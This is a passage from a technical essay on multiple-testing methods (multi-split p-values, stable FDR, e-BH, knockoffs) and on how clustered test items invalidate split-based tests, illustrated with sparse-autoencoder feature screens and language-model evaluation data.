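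The difference is important if the p-values come from permutations, where the analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as extreme as the real data. With N shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ takes over 1.3 million shuffles per split, or over 65 million for 50 splits. Reaching 0.0005 takes about 2,000 per split.

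The table also shows the z a feature needs to pass, computed from all 4,096 sentences together. These thresholds are for two-sided tests and many random splits into equal halves, under the assumption that the sentences are independent.

| Procedure (FWER of 5%) | Raw p-value needed | Shuffles per split | z needed on all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided data, correct for 32,768 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 655,000 (no splits) | 4.8 |
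| Combine, then correct for 32,768 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ (median) | 1.3 million | 7.0 |
| Choose 50 per split, correct, then combine | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ (median) | 2,000 | 5.4 |

Correcting within each split recovers most of the power that combining first would lose, but a feature still has to be stronger to be detected than it would on the undivided data. FDR control doesn't make the first discovery any easier. Combining first and then applying BY would require a median raw p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁸ for a single discovery, which would take about 14 million shuffles per split.

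Formulas based on the normal distribution avoid the shuffling, but for a p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ they have to be accurate almost five standard errors from the mean, and they are least reliable for rarely active features. An exact test may be unable to give such features a small enough p-value. Suppose a test half contains equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, and a feature is active only in positive ones. If the test uses only whether the feature is active, it needs at least 22 active sentences to reach 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 12 to reach 0.0005. A feature active in only ten sentences of a typical test half therefore can't pass under either order, however well it matches the label.

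### Resampling the whole family at once

Vesely, Goeman and Finos (2022), in *Resampling-Based Multisplit Inference for High-Dimensional Regression*, avoid both extremely small p-values and the doubling of the median. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the data many times, and in each split calculate how much each observation in the test half contributes to the evidence for each chosen variable.
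2. Add up the contributions over all splits to get one standardised score per variable.
3. Flip the signs of randomly chosen observations, using the same flips in every split, and recalculate all the scores. Repeat this many times.
4. Record the largest absolute score over all variables for the original data and for each set of flips. At the 5% level, a variable passes if its own absolute score exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima.

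Each maximum covers the whole family, so the number of flips doesn't have to grow with the number of variables. At the 5% level, the method needs at least 20 versions of the data, including the original. Using the same flips in every split preserves the dependence between splits, so the method doesn't have to allow for the worst possible dependence.

Vesely and colleagues tested the method on the bacterial data with five relevant genes and an idealised selection step that always kept all five. Over 1,000 simulated outcomes, it reported 3.9 genes on average, with an FWER between 4.5% and 4.8%. A faster approximate version reported 3.1 genes with 10 splits and 3.4 with 50. In every setting where the approximate version controlled the FWER, it was more powerful than the multi-split procedure.

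The approximate version did not control the FWER in simulations with highly correlated variables, unless the signal was very weak. It also did not control it on the bacterial data, at every sample size from 30 to 70, when the Lasso replaced the idealised selection step. On the real measurements of vitamin production in these bacteria, it found one gene, which the multi-split procedure also found.

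For a fixed list of features tested one at a time, an analyst can use the maximum without splitting or selecting. In the sentiment screen, the analyst shuffles the labels of all 4,096 sentences 999 times and records the largest absolute z over the 32,768 features after each shuffle. A feature passes if its absolute z on the real labels exceeds the 95th percentile of the maxima from the real and shuffled labels. This controls the FWER if the sentences are independent and the useless features are jointly unrelated to the label, and it takes 999 shuffles instead of 65 million.

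## Combining lists of discoveries instead of p-values

Some screening methods return a list of discoveries instead of p-values, and the list changes with the random seed. A common response is to run the whole procedure many times and keep the candidates that most runs find. Even if every run controls the FDR, this does not guarantee FDR control for the combined list.

### Why "found in most runs" is not enough

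Suppose a family has 100 real features of about equal, moderate strength and one useless feature that looks good by chance in this dataset. Each run finds 40 of the real features, a different 40 each time, and 60% of the runs also find the useless one. False discoveries make up 1.5% of a run's list on average. But each real feature appears in only about 40% of the runs, so a majority rule discards all 100 and reports only the useless feature. In practice some real effects would probably be strong enough to pass, but the rule does not prevent this outcome.

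A majority rule limits the number of false discoveries. If a run makes v false discoveries on average, Markov's inequality implies that the expected number of useless candidates selected in at least half of the runs is at most 2v. But the FDR is the expected share of false discoveries in a list, so it can still be high if the majority list is much shorter than the lists from single runs. In *Derandomized knockoffs*, Ren and Barber (2022) discuss an earlier method that keeps the features selected in at least a fixed fraction of runs. This method has a proven bound on the expected number of false discoveries, but they write that a direct bound on the FDR appears impossible.

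An analyst could also drop the cut-off and report the frequencies. Ramdas (2026), in *The stable false discovery rate*, treats such a report as a set of partial discoveries, so a candidate found in 30% of the runs counts as 0.3 of a discovery. This approach can also fail. In Ramdas's counterexample, only A of the three candidates A, B and C has a real effect. There are twenty analyses, and the data include a random whole number J from 1 to 20. Analysis b always reports A, and adds B and C only if J equals b. With probability 1/20, two of its three discoveries are false, so each analysis has an FDR of 1/30.

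In every dataset, exactly one of the twenty analyses makes false discoveries, so the averaged frequencies are always 1, 0.05 and 0.05. The useless candidates account for 0.1 of the total of 1.1. That share is 1/11, almost three times the FDR of any single analysis. It is this high because the analysis with the false discoveries also has the longest list. Each false discovery is only a third of that list, but the averaged frequencies give it as much weight as A has in a list of one.

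### The stable false discovery rate

Ramdas solves this by giving every run the same total weight:

1. Run an FDR procedure B times on the same candidates.
2. In each run, give every discovery 1 divided by the number of discoveries in that run, and give all other candidates 0.
3. Average these numbers over the runs.
4. If no run came back empty, divide all the averages by the largest one.

The result is an allocation aᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate i. The stable FDR is the expected value of

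(sum of aᵢ over useless candidates) / max(1, sum of aᵢ over all candidates).

If every allocation is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary FDR.

For this four-step wrapper, the stable FDR equals the average of the runs' ordinary FDRs, however strongly the runs depend on one another. After step 2, the useless candidates' share of a run's allocation equals that run's false share. Step 3 averages these shares, and step 4 leaves the average unchanged because it multiplies all allocations by the same number. In the counterexample, the allocations after step 3 are 29/30, 1/60 and 1/60, so the useless candidates' share is 1/30 of the total.

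Ramdas also simulated a case with BH at 10% in which ten real effects are always significant and 90 useless candidates share a single p-value in each run. A run therefore reports either 10 candidates or all 100, and each run has an FDR of 9%. Over 120 runs, the raw frequencies had a stable FDR of about 20%, compared with 9% for the wrapper. The difference depends on how much the lists vary in length. If the longest list is never more than c times as long as the shortest, and either all the lists are empty or none are, the FDR of the raw frequencies is at most c times the target.

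The runs may differ in the split, the test statistic or the preprocessing, as long as the analyst fixes these choices in advance and each run controls the FDR for the same candidates. A single run that selects no features can change the scale abruptly. If 99 of 100 runs select 20 features each and the last selects none, the wrapper skips step 4, and a feature selected in all 99 gets about 0.05 instead of 1. Ramdas gives a smoother version for this reason. The scale is also relative, since the most persistent feature gets 1 even if many runs don't select it, so it is best to publish the raw frequencies and list lengths as well.

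The guarantee covers the allocations as a whole. Suppose a researcher runs 20aᵢ intervention experiments on feature i, so that a feature with a full allocation of 1 gets 20. If the allocations always add up to at least 1, the share of experiments run on useless features averages no more than the target. Keeping only the features above some cut-off requires a new error analysis. In the example with 100 real features, the useless feature gets an allocation of 1, which is only 1.5% of the total, and the real ones get about 0.67 each. A cut-off of 0.7 would keep only the useless feature.

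Ramdas tested whether higher allocations go with better replication by reanalysing measurements of 7,129 gene probes from 38 patients with one of two types of leukaemia. The reanalysis ran BH 120 times at 10%, varying the test statistic, the treatment of weak measurements and the patients included. The resulting lists contained between 178 and 951 probes each. Sixty-six probes appeared in every list and 4,655 in none. Ramdas then checked which probes were also significant, in the same direction, in a separate cohort of 34 patients. The share of probes that met this criterion rose from 5.5% among those with positive allocations up to 0.25, to 51.3% among those with allocations above 0.75.

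Persistent findings replicated more often, but small p-values would probably have predicted replication too. The wrapper's advantage over simpler reports was small. Weighted by allocation, 32.9% of its discoveries had support in the second cohort, compared with 31.3% for raw frequencies and 30.3% for one BH analysis of all 38 patients. That single analysis also found more supported probes, 217 compared with the wrapper's total supported allocation of 158. A probe without support in the second cohort may still have a real effect, because that cohort had only 34 patients.

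### Turning lists into e-values

A researcher who needs a definite list can get one by way of e-values. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced the e-BH procedure:

1. Sort the m e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least m/(q × k).
3. Report the candidates with the k largest e-values.

e-BH is equivalent to applying BH to the reciprocals of the e-values, but it keeps the FDR at or below q under any dependence, without the stricter thresholds of BY. If e-BH reports R candidates, each has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most q/m times that e-value. Summing over the useless candidates in the list shows that their share of it is at most q/m times the sum of all useless candidates' e-values. This sum has an expected value of at most m, so the FDR is at most q.

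The argument uses only the sum of the useless candidates' e-values, so an analyst can convert any list from a procedure with a known FDR bound into e-values, as Sun and colleagues describe. If a procedure with an FDR of at most q₁ reports R of m candidates, each reported candidate gets m/(q₁R) and all others get 0. The useless candidates' e-values then add up to m/q₁ times the fraction of the list that is false, which is at most m in expectation. The analyst averages each candidate's e-values over the runs and applies e-BH at the final level q. The final list has an FDR of at most q for any number of runs.

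Using the same level for the runs and the final list can reduce power to zero. Suppose every run at 10% finds the same 90 real features and 10 useless ones that differ each time. Each real feature has an e-value of m/(0.1 × 100), or m/10, in every run, but a list of 90 requires e-values of at least m/(0.1 × 90), or m/9. The useless features' e-values average close to 0, so e-BH reports nothing. Ren and Barber recommend running each procedure at half the final level, which worked well throughout their simulations. At 5%, each run would find about 95 features, and the real ones would have e-values of about m/4.7, which is above the required m/9.

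This conversion could help in the model comparison by Pope and colleagues, where each complete rerun is expensive. Suppose the candidates are the 135 prompt groups of the largest collection, and each of three runs validates 41 of them with BH at 5%. A group validated in a run gets an e-value of 135/(0.05 × 41), or about 66, from that run. If at least 21 groups pass in all three runs, e-BH at 10% reports them. This is valid provided that BH controlled the FDR in each run.

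Allowing any dependence again lowers power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often much lower than the target, and develops a way to recover some of the lost power. Sun and colleagues point out that this method is hard to apply to data splitting because it requires generating new data under the null hypothesis. Ordinary e-values also need to be very large when many hypotheses are tested. In the sentiment screen at 5%, a single discovery requires an e-value of at least 655,360. The feature with z = 5, whose average e-value over many splits was about 1,140, would pass only if there were at least 575 discoveries in total.

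### Inclusion rates and averaged rankings

*False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2020) avoids p-values. It estimates each feature's effect separately on two halves of the data, giving b₁ and b₂, and computes a mirror statistic such as |b₁ + b₂| − |b₁ − b₂|. This statistic is large and positive if both estimates are large and have the same sign. For a feature with no effect, it is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of features below −t estimates the number of features above t that have no effect. The method chooses the smallest t at which this estimate is at most a fraction q of the number of features above t.

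The procedure for merging many splits computes each feature's inclusion rate, which equals Ramdas's allocation after step 3. It discards features in increasing order of inclusion rate, as long as the discarded rates sum to at most q, and reports the rest. If the discarded features were exactly the useless ones, the average share of false discoveries in the individual splits' lists would be at most q.

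The proof therefore depends on the ranking and holds only in large samples. If real effects are rare, each real feature must outrank all the useless ones with probability approaching 1. When Sun and colleagues simulated 800 observations of 2,000 variables with weak signals, the method often exceeded its 10% target.

When the ranking is accurate, inclusion rates recover most of the power that a single split loses. Dai and colleagues simulated a simple model with a separate test for each candidate, in which two candidates had p-values of 0.020 and 0.021 on the full data. A single split put them in the wrong order almost half the time. With 5,000 observations, the inclusion rates almost always put them in the right order. For the sentiment screen, this would be unnecessary because the analyst can use the full-data p-values from the start.

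The FDR Stabilizer, which Sun and colleagues proposed in December 2025, merges rankings instead. It averages each candidate's score over the runs and reports the top s candidates, where s is the average list length, rounded up. In their simulations, it kept the FDR at or below the target and found more real features than averaging e-values did, which had almost no power when signals were weak.

But its guarantee is weaker. Sun and colleagues present the last step as e-BH, but acknowledge that the e-values behind it may not be valid. Their bound on the FDR starts from that of the base procedure and adds terms for ranking errors, the limited number of runs and rounding. The rounding term is at least 1 divided by the number of real effects, so it is small only when there are many real effects. In Ramdas's counterexample, the twenty lists have an average length of 1.1, which the method rounds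 up to 2. It therefore always reports A and one useless candidate, which gives it an FDR of 50%, although each analysis has an FDR of 1/30.

The table shows these methods applied to the earlier example with 100 real features and one useless feature. Each run uses a 5% level, and some real features are found very slightly more often than others.

| Way of merging the lists | Real features reported | Useless features reported |
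|---|---|---|
| Keep what most runs find | 0 | 1 |
| Averaged e-values, final level 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged e-values, final level 10% | 100 | 1 |
| Inclusion rates, level 5% | 95 | 1 |
| FDR Stabilizer | 40 | 1 |

Averaged e-values are close to all-or-nothing here. At a final level of 5%, the real features miss the threshold by about half a percent.

### Knockoffs and their random copies

Knockoffs also count positive and negative scores, but they compare each feature with an artificial copy instead of comparing two halves of the data. The analyst generates the copies without looking at the labels. The copies must resemble the real features so closely that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. A regression on features and copies together then gives each feature a score W, which is the size of its own coefficient minus the size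 of its copy's coefficient. A useless feature is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The analyst reports all features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive value that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

"Useless" has a narrower meaning here than in the sentiment screen. The null hypothesis is that the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide.

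Because of the 1 in the numerator, a list at q = 10% has either at least ten entries or none. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) describes the method as nearly powerless when fewer than 1/q features have detectable effects.

Because the copies are random, two analysts can get different lists without splitting the data. The derandomised knockoffs of Ren and Barber generate many sets of copies, convert each resulting list into e-values, average them and apply e-BH. The e-value for a reported feature is m divided by the numerator above, which is at least m/(q₁R). In simulations with 50 sets of copies, the method had about as much power as ordinary knockoffs when signals were strong and less when they were weak. Its results also varied much less between reruns. Ren and Barber then looked for drug-resistance mutations in 1,840 HIV samples, repeating each analysis 50 times.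 With derandomised knockoffs, nearly all of the 219 mutations were selected in either almost every run or almost none, whereas ordinary knockoffs selected many of them in only some runs.

### The knockoff study of SAE features

Enkhbayar applied ordinary knockoffs at q = 10% to the 512 most active features in the sentiment screen and selected 129. All results come from one set of knockoff copies, generated with the seed 2025, so the study can't show how many of the 129 features would be selected again with a different seed. At least one feature narrowly missed selection, with a score of 0.157 against a threshold of 0.158.

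Repeating the analysis would take little computation, because each new set of copies needs only another regression with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. Running fifty sets at a level of 5%, then applying e-BH at 10%, would probably give a list that depends much less on the seed. The list could still contain errors that remain whatever the seed. In one of Ramdas's simulations, a useless feature kept a substantial allocation after averaging over 256 sets of copies.

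A more serious problem is that Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with the same means and roughly the same covariances as the activations. SAE activations are usually zero or positive, and one of the ten highest-scoring features is active in only 5% of the sentences. Its copy takes both positive and negative values and is practically never zero, so the two are easy to tell apart and the swapping condition fails. The study's abstract mentions the normal approximation, but Enkhbayar also writes that the guarantee doesn't require normality.

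A normal copy reproduces only averages and pairwise correlations. Suppose sentiment depends on whether feature A is active at all, and a useless feature B tends to be active in the same sentences. B may then help the regression capture A's effect in a way that B's copy can't, which would raise B's score and make a false discovery more likely.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the possible excess in the FDR is proportional to the error in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others. They also cite heavy-tailed examples in which matching the means and covariances was not enough. Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2025) report in *When Knockoffs fail* a massive increase in false positives when the swapping condition fails.

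Other results are more reassuring. *Nonparametric Bayesian Knockoff Generators for Feature Selection Under Complex Data Structure* (2021) tested normal copies on simulated counts of gut bacteria and other microbes, which contain many zeros. The normal copies controlled the FDR better than the paper's own method, and their main drawback was lower power. *ARK* (2023) also found robust FDR control in simulations that estimated the feature distribution from the same data. Enkhbayar's list may therefore have an acceptable FDR, but the finite-sample guarantee doesn't cover it.

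A researcher could build better copies without more labels by running the SAE on a large amount of unlabelled text and modelling the distribution of its activations, including the zeros. Blain and colleagues construct copies by predicting each feature from all the others, which restored error control in their experiments.

The FDR is the average false share over datasets and copies, so the share can be much higher in a particular list. In Ramdas's simulation with BH, every run has an FDR of 9%, but whenever a run reports 100 candidates, 90 of them are false. Even with perfect copies, Enkhbayar could therefore claim only that the procedure produces lists with an average false share of at most 10%, not that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

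Some of the study's supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. The average score of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, but selecting the highest quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar measured the classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences used to fit it. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative scores as signs of misleading features, although useless features should have negative scores half of the time. The method relies on this to estimate the number of false discoveries.

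The study also does not show that the other 75% of the 512 features carry no information about sentiment. A feature can be missing from the list because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. A feature can also be on the list only because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 features that Enkhbayar left out.

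## What related test items do to a split-based test

Every guarantee so far assumes that the items are independent. In a language-model screen they often aren't, because researchers fill in one template many times, paraphrase a question, or sample several responses to one prompt. Each of these practices produces a group of related items, called a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster, because they share the prompt's difficulty, topic and influence on the model. In one of its tests, 195 prompt identifiers belonged to only 75 distinct prompts.

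### Three kinds of dependence

Candidates can depend on one another, for example when two SAE features are active in the same sentences. The multi-split procedure allows for this because its proof adds up the candidates' error probabilities and averages them over splits, and both steps work under any dependence.

Items within the test half can also be related. The data then contain less information than the test assumes, so its standard error is too small. The same problem occurs without any splitting, even when the researcher named the candidate in advance.

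The third kind is dependence between the two halves. Suppose an altered model happens to give short answers to one template for reference letters, and five of the template's ten prompts land in each half. A language model reads the selection half and proposes "gives shorter answers", and the test half seems to confirm it. But the effect in both halves comes from the wording of that one template, so the test isn't independent of the selection, even if the standard error is correct.

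### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation ρ is the correlation between two items from the same cluster. If every cluster has m items, the variance of an average is larger than it would be with independent items by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula follows from adding variances. If each item has variance 1, the sum of m independent items has variance m. In a cluster, each of the m items also has covariance ρ with the m − 1 others, which adds m(m − 1)ρ. Dividing the total by m gives the design effect.

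*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. With 25 prompts per template (m = 25) and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones. When ρ is 1, the design effect equals m. *GYROval* (2026) is close to this case because it runs each of 225 questions 30 times at a setting where a model's answers hardly vary. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

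The correlation must be computed on the quantity the test averages. When two models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt affects both, and much of its effect cancels in the comparison. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines which people language models mention in their answers, therefore doesn't apply a between-prompt design effect when comparing models, because doing so would correct in the wrong direction. But the difference between the models may vary from template to template, and that variation doesn't cancel. In the sentiment screen, sentences from one review would usually share a label, so little would cancel there either.

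### Ten items per cluster

A simple model shows how large both problems can be. Let the score of item i in cluster c be

μ + u_c + e_ci,

where μ is the effect in question, u_c is a random shift shared by the whole cluster, and e_ci is noise specific to the item. Statisticians call this a random-intercept model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of it for benchmark questions that come in clusters. It gives every pair of items in a cluster the same correlation, which is a simplification when, say, two responses to one prompt are more alike than responses to two paraphrases.

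Suppose there are 100 clusters of ten items, and each split puts five items from every cluster in each half. The shared shift contributes 0.3 of each score's variance of 1, so ρ is 0.3. Real values vary widely. *Who Gets Named* reports 0.27 for one of its outcomes, while *RefusalBench* (2026) reports 0.022 for refusals of biology prompts.

With five items per cluster in the test half, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the true standard error is √2.2, or 1.48, times the one that ignores clusters. A one-sided test at the 0.001 level requires a z of 3.09. If the analyst ignores the clusters, a candidate passes when its z under the true standard error is only 2.08 (3.09/1.48). A candidate with no effect (μ = 0) reaches that value with probability 0.019, about 19 times the intended rate.

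The averages of the two halves are also correlated, because both halves share the same cluster shifts. Each average has a variance of (0.3 + 0.7/5)/100 = 0.0044, and the shared shifts account for 0.3/100 = 0.0030 of it. The correlation is therefore 0.0030/0.0044, or 0.68.

Suppose an analyst screens 1,000 independent candidates, none with a real effect, and keeps the one with the highest z in the selection half. That candidate's true z in the selection half averages 3.24, the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal values. Its true z in the test half would average 0 if the halves were independent, but with a correlation of 0.68 between them it averages 0.68 × 3.24 = 2.2. Ignoring the clusters inflates this to 2.2 × 1.48, or about 3.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.0005.

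A cluster-robust standard error, computed from the variation between clusters, brings the average z back down to 2.2. That corrects the first error but not the second, so the selected candidate would still pass a one-sided 5% test in more than three quarters of datasets.

If the analyst splits the items at random, ignoring clusters, the number of items per cluster in each half varies around five. The correlation between the halves is 0.57, and the average z without a cluster correction is 2.9, so the leak is a little smaller.

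The table gives the same calculations for other cluster sizes and correlations. The last column is the average z in the test half, without a cluster correction, for the best of 1,000 useless candidates.

| Items per cluster in each half | ρ | Design effect | Error rate of a 0.001 test | Correlation between halves | Average z of the best useless candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
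| 5 | 0.022 | 1.1 | 0.0015 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 2.1 | 0.016 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0045 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.019 | 0.68 | 3.3 |

The first row could describe prompts that each have one paraphrase in the other half. No two items in the test half are related, so the standard error is correct and a cluster correction would change nothing. But the paraphrases still leak information about the test half into the selection, so a 5% test of the best-scoring useless candidate gives a false positive about 24% of the time.

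The third row shows that a low correlation offers little protection when clusters are large. Pope and colleagues avoided this leak by splitting their data by prompt.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. The correlation between the halves is mρ divided by the design effect, where m is the number of items per cluster within one half. Adding clusters doesn't change this correlation, and adding items to each cluster pushes it towards 1.

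### Why more splits can't repair the p-values

Random splitting makes the p-values from different splits exchangeable, no matter how the items are related. *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* notes that this holds whether or not the null hypothesis is true.

But the combining rules also need each p-value to be valid on its own, which Gasparin and colleagues call the "minimum necessary assumption". For twice the median at the 5% level, the Markov argument bounds the error rate at twice the probability that a single split gives a p-value of 0.025 or less. If the p-values are valid, that probability is at most 0.025, so the bound is 5%. In the example, if the analyst ignores the clusters, the probability for a useless candidate is 0.093, and the bound rises to about 19%.

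With many splits, the actual error rate for a candidate named in advance is about 7.5%, well below the bound, because such rules are conservative for most kinds of data, as *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* points out. That gap can hide a mild violation, but it is too small to offset the effect of selecting from 1,000 candidates.

A cleverer rule for combining the p-values wouldn't help if the analyst splits the items at random and ignores clusters in the test, because neither step uses cluster membership. Relabelling which items belong together would leave every p-value unchanged. The same list of p-values could therefore come from a real effect in independent items or from a few lucky clusters, and no formula applied to the list can distinguish the two cases.

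An analyst can't detect the problem from the spread of the results either. Across random splits of the same data, the z computed without a cluster correction has a standard deviation of about 0.7, whether or not the items are clustered. If the analyst puts exactly half of each cluster on each side of the split, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6, so the results look slightly more stable than they would with independent items.

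More elaborate methods rely on the same assumption. Guo and Shah's rank-transformed subsampling estimates how the splits depend on one another, but it takes the null distribution of a single split as given. If that distribution is too narrow because the analyst ignored clusters, the error carries over to the result. Ritzwoller and Romano prove that testing with their stopping procedure is valid when the items are independent and identically distributed and each split gives a valid p-value. With clustered items, two analysts using the procedure can still get p-values that are within 0.001 of each other but invalid.

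### A reproducible false discovery

We can apply the full multi-split procedure to the same example. In each split, the analyst keeps the ten strongest of 1,000 useless candidates, multiplies their test-half p-values by ten, and tests at the 5% level. The multi-split analyst repeats this many times and reports candidates for which twice the median adjusted p-value is at most 0.05. The table gives approximate results for one-sided tests.

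| Items and standard errors | False discoveries per dataset, single split | False discoveries per dataset, many splits | Datasets with a false discovery, many splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| Clusters in both halves, ignored | 5.4 | 4.2 | 98% |
| Clusters in both halves, cluster-robust errors | 1.6 | 0.8 | 56% |

When test items are independent, the multi-split procedure's error rate is far below its 5% target. But it makes a false discovery in nearly every dataset if the same clusters of related items appear in both halves of the data, and using correct standard errors only reduces this to just over half of datasets.

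Two analysts who each use a single split and ignore the clusters would report about five useless candidates each, with about three on both lists. If they use many splits instead, both would report the same four useless candidates. The extra splits remove the disagreement that would have given them a reason to doubt the results, but leave most of the false discoveries in place. In the case discussed in an earlier section, the test level kept reproducible false discoveries rare, but they are the usual outcome when the clusters are ignored.

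The feature with z = 5 in the sentiment screen would be vulnerable too. Suppose the 4,096 sentences came from reviews of about ten sentences each, with a shared label and a correlation of 0.3 within each review. The design effect on the full data would be 3.7, so the feature's true z would be only 5/√3.7, or 2.6. About 300 of the 32,768 features would be at least that far from zero by chance. Yet the analyst would see a z of around 3.5 in the test half, whatever the seed.

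### When splitting is valid despite dependence

Requiring complete independence between the halves would rule out most data collected over time. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) lists this requirement among the drawbacks of splitting, because it is not obvious how to extend the method to dependent data. *Sample Splitting and Weak Assumption Inference For Time Series* (Lunde, 2019) gives a precise condition under which some dependence is harmless.

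Call the selection half A and the test half B, and let T be the test statistic for whatever candidate A led the analyst to choose. Now imagine a second test half B′ with the same distribution as B but no connection to A. Splitting is asymptotically valid if

distance between [distribution of T(B) given A] and [distribution of T(B′) given A] → 0

in probability as the dataset grows. In other words, knowing the selection half must eventually reveal nothing relevant about the test statistic. With independent items, the two distributions are identical at any sample size.

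Lunde proves that this holds for many time series if the analyst cuts the series once in the middle, chooses on the first half and tests on the second. The proof uses an imagined gap after the cut. If the dependence fades over time, observations beyond a long enough gap are almost unrelated to the selection half. If dropping the observations in the gap also barely changes the test statistic, then the statistic from the complete test half is almost unrelated to the selection half too. For an average of n observations, dropping somewhat fewer than √n of them makes no noticeable difference.

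The theorem also requires that the choice come from a fixed finite set with probability approaching 1. A frozen dictionary of SAE features meets this requirement, but it's less clear whether descriptions written freely by a language model do.

Lunde also gives an example in which splitting fails. The statistic gives the first observation after the cut a weight that doesn't shrink as the series grows, and that observation is related to the last one before the cut. The selection half therefore always carries some information about the result. Leaving a gap between the halves would solve this.

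A random division of clustered items can't leave a gap between the halves, because every test item has relatives in the selection half and dropping them all would empty the test half. In the example with ten items per cluster, the true z on an unconnected test half B′ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given the selection half, the true z on the real test half has a mean of 0.68 times the selection half's z and a standard deviation of 0.73. These numbers are the same with 100 clusters or 100,000, so the distance between the two distributions does not shrink as clusters are added, and the condition fails.

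The same is true of time series if the analyst divides the observations at random, since neighbouring observations then land in different halves. Lunde's result covers a single cut between contiguous halves, so it can't justify averaging over thousands of random splits.

A split-based test can in principle still be valid when its halves are related. Neufeld and colleagues describe a general method that allows the selection and test data to overlap or depend on each other, provided that the test accounts for what the selection revealed. In the example, the analyst could subtract 0.68 times the selection half's z from the test half's z and divide the result by 0.73. The best useless candidate would then no longer stand out. But this requires knowing the intra-cluster correlation of every candidate, so it is simpler to keep each cluster on one side of the split, as *Methods of Selective Inference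 for Linear Mixed Models* (D'Alessandro and Thoresen, 2025) recommends.

### When the claim concerns only these clusters

All of this assumes the researcher wants to generalise to clusters outside the dataset. If the claim concerns only the clusters in the dataset, their shifts are part of the effect being measured, not a source of error.

D'Alessandro and Thoresen describe two views of clustered data that correspond to these two claims. In the marginal view, the cluster shifts are random, so items from the same cluster are correlated. In the conditional view, the shifts are fixed and only the noise around them is random. Under this second view, the items in a random-intercept model are independent, and so are the two halves.

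For the best of the 1,000 useless candidates, the average shift over the 100 clusters is typically about 0.15 standard deviations of an item's score. It would therefore be true that these 100 templates bring out the behaviour, and new responses to the same templates would confirm it. But new templates would give an average near zero, so the broader claim that the model shows this behaviour would be false. Splitting by item is valid for the narrower claim about these 100 templates. The test that ignores clusters is slightly conservative for that claim, because its standard error includes variation between clusters, which is not a source of error when the templates are fixed.

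The narrower claim is also weak. The average shift across 100 clusters is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every candidate has some effect on these particular templates. With enough responses per template, two-sided tests would detect an effect for almost all 1,000 candidates, and nearly all of these findings would be correct. A researcher who chooses this target should therefore estimate how large each effect is instead of only testing whether it exists.

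Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, simulated a population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment had an effect of +1 in half of the clusters and −1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They assigned the treatment at random to individuals and drew 10,000 random samples from the whole population, so all 100 clusters were represented. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true average effect in 95% of the samples. Cluster-robust intervals were much wider and contained it in nearly all of them. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the cluster-robust intervals would have been right and the ordinary ones too narrow.

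The data would look the same in both cases, because you can't tell from a sample whether there are clusters outside it. The researcher has to decide based on how they collected the items and what the claim covers. There are also intermediate cases. In the setting that Abadie and colleagues analyse, the usual cluster-robust variance is too large by an amount proportional to the share of the population's clusters in the sample. If only 60 templates are of interest and a benchmark uses 50 of them, the usual cluster-robust standard errors would be too large.

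Prompt templates rarely come from such a short list. A researcher who writes 100 templates for evasiveness could have written thousands of others, and usually wants to know how the model behaves on those too. The templates' shifts then have to be treated as random, even though the researcher didn't draw the templates at random from a list.

In the model comparison by Pope and colleagues, the effect of related prompts depends on how the claim is worded. Each null hypothesis concerns one group of prompts, so that group's peculiarities are part of what is being tested. If the claim extends to new prompts of the same kind, near-duplicates within a group can still leak information between the halves. If someone cites the validated descriptions as evidence of how the edited model behaves in general, the groups become a sample of clusters, and 400 ratings from one group are evidence from only one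 cluster.

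## Splitting and testing by cluster

A screen with related items needs four steps, in this order:

1. Decide which items belong together before looking at any scores.
2. Assign whole clusters at random to the selection half or the test half.
3. Compute each chosen candidate's p-value from the variation between clusters in the test half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random assignments, and combine the p-values by a rule fixed in advance.

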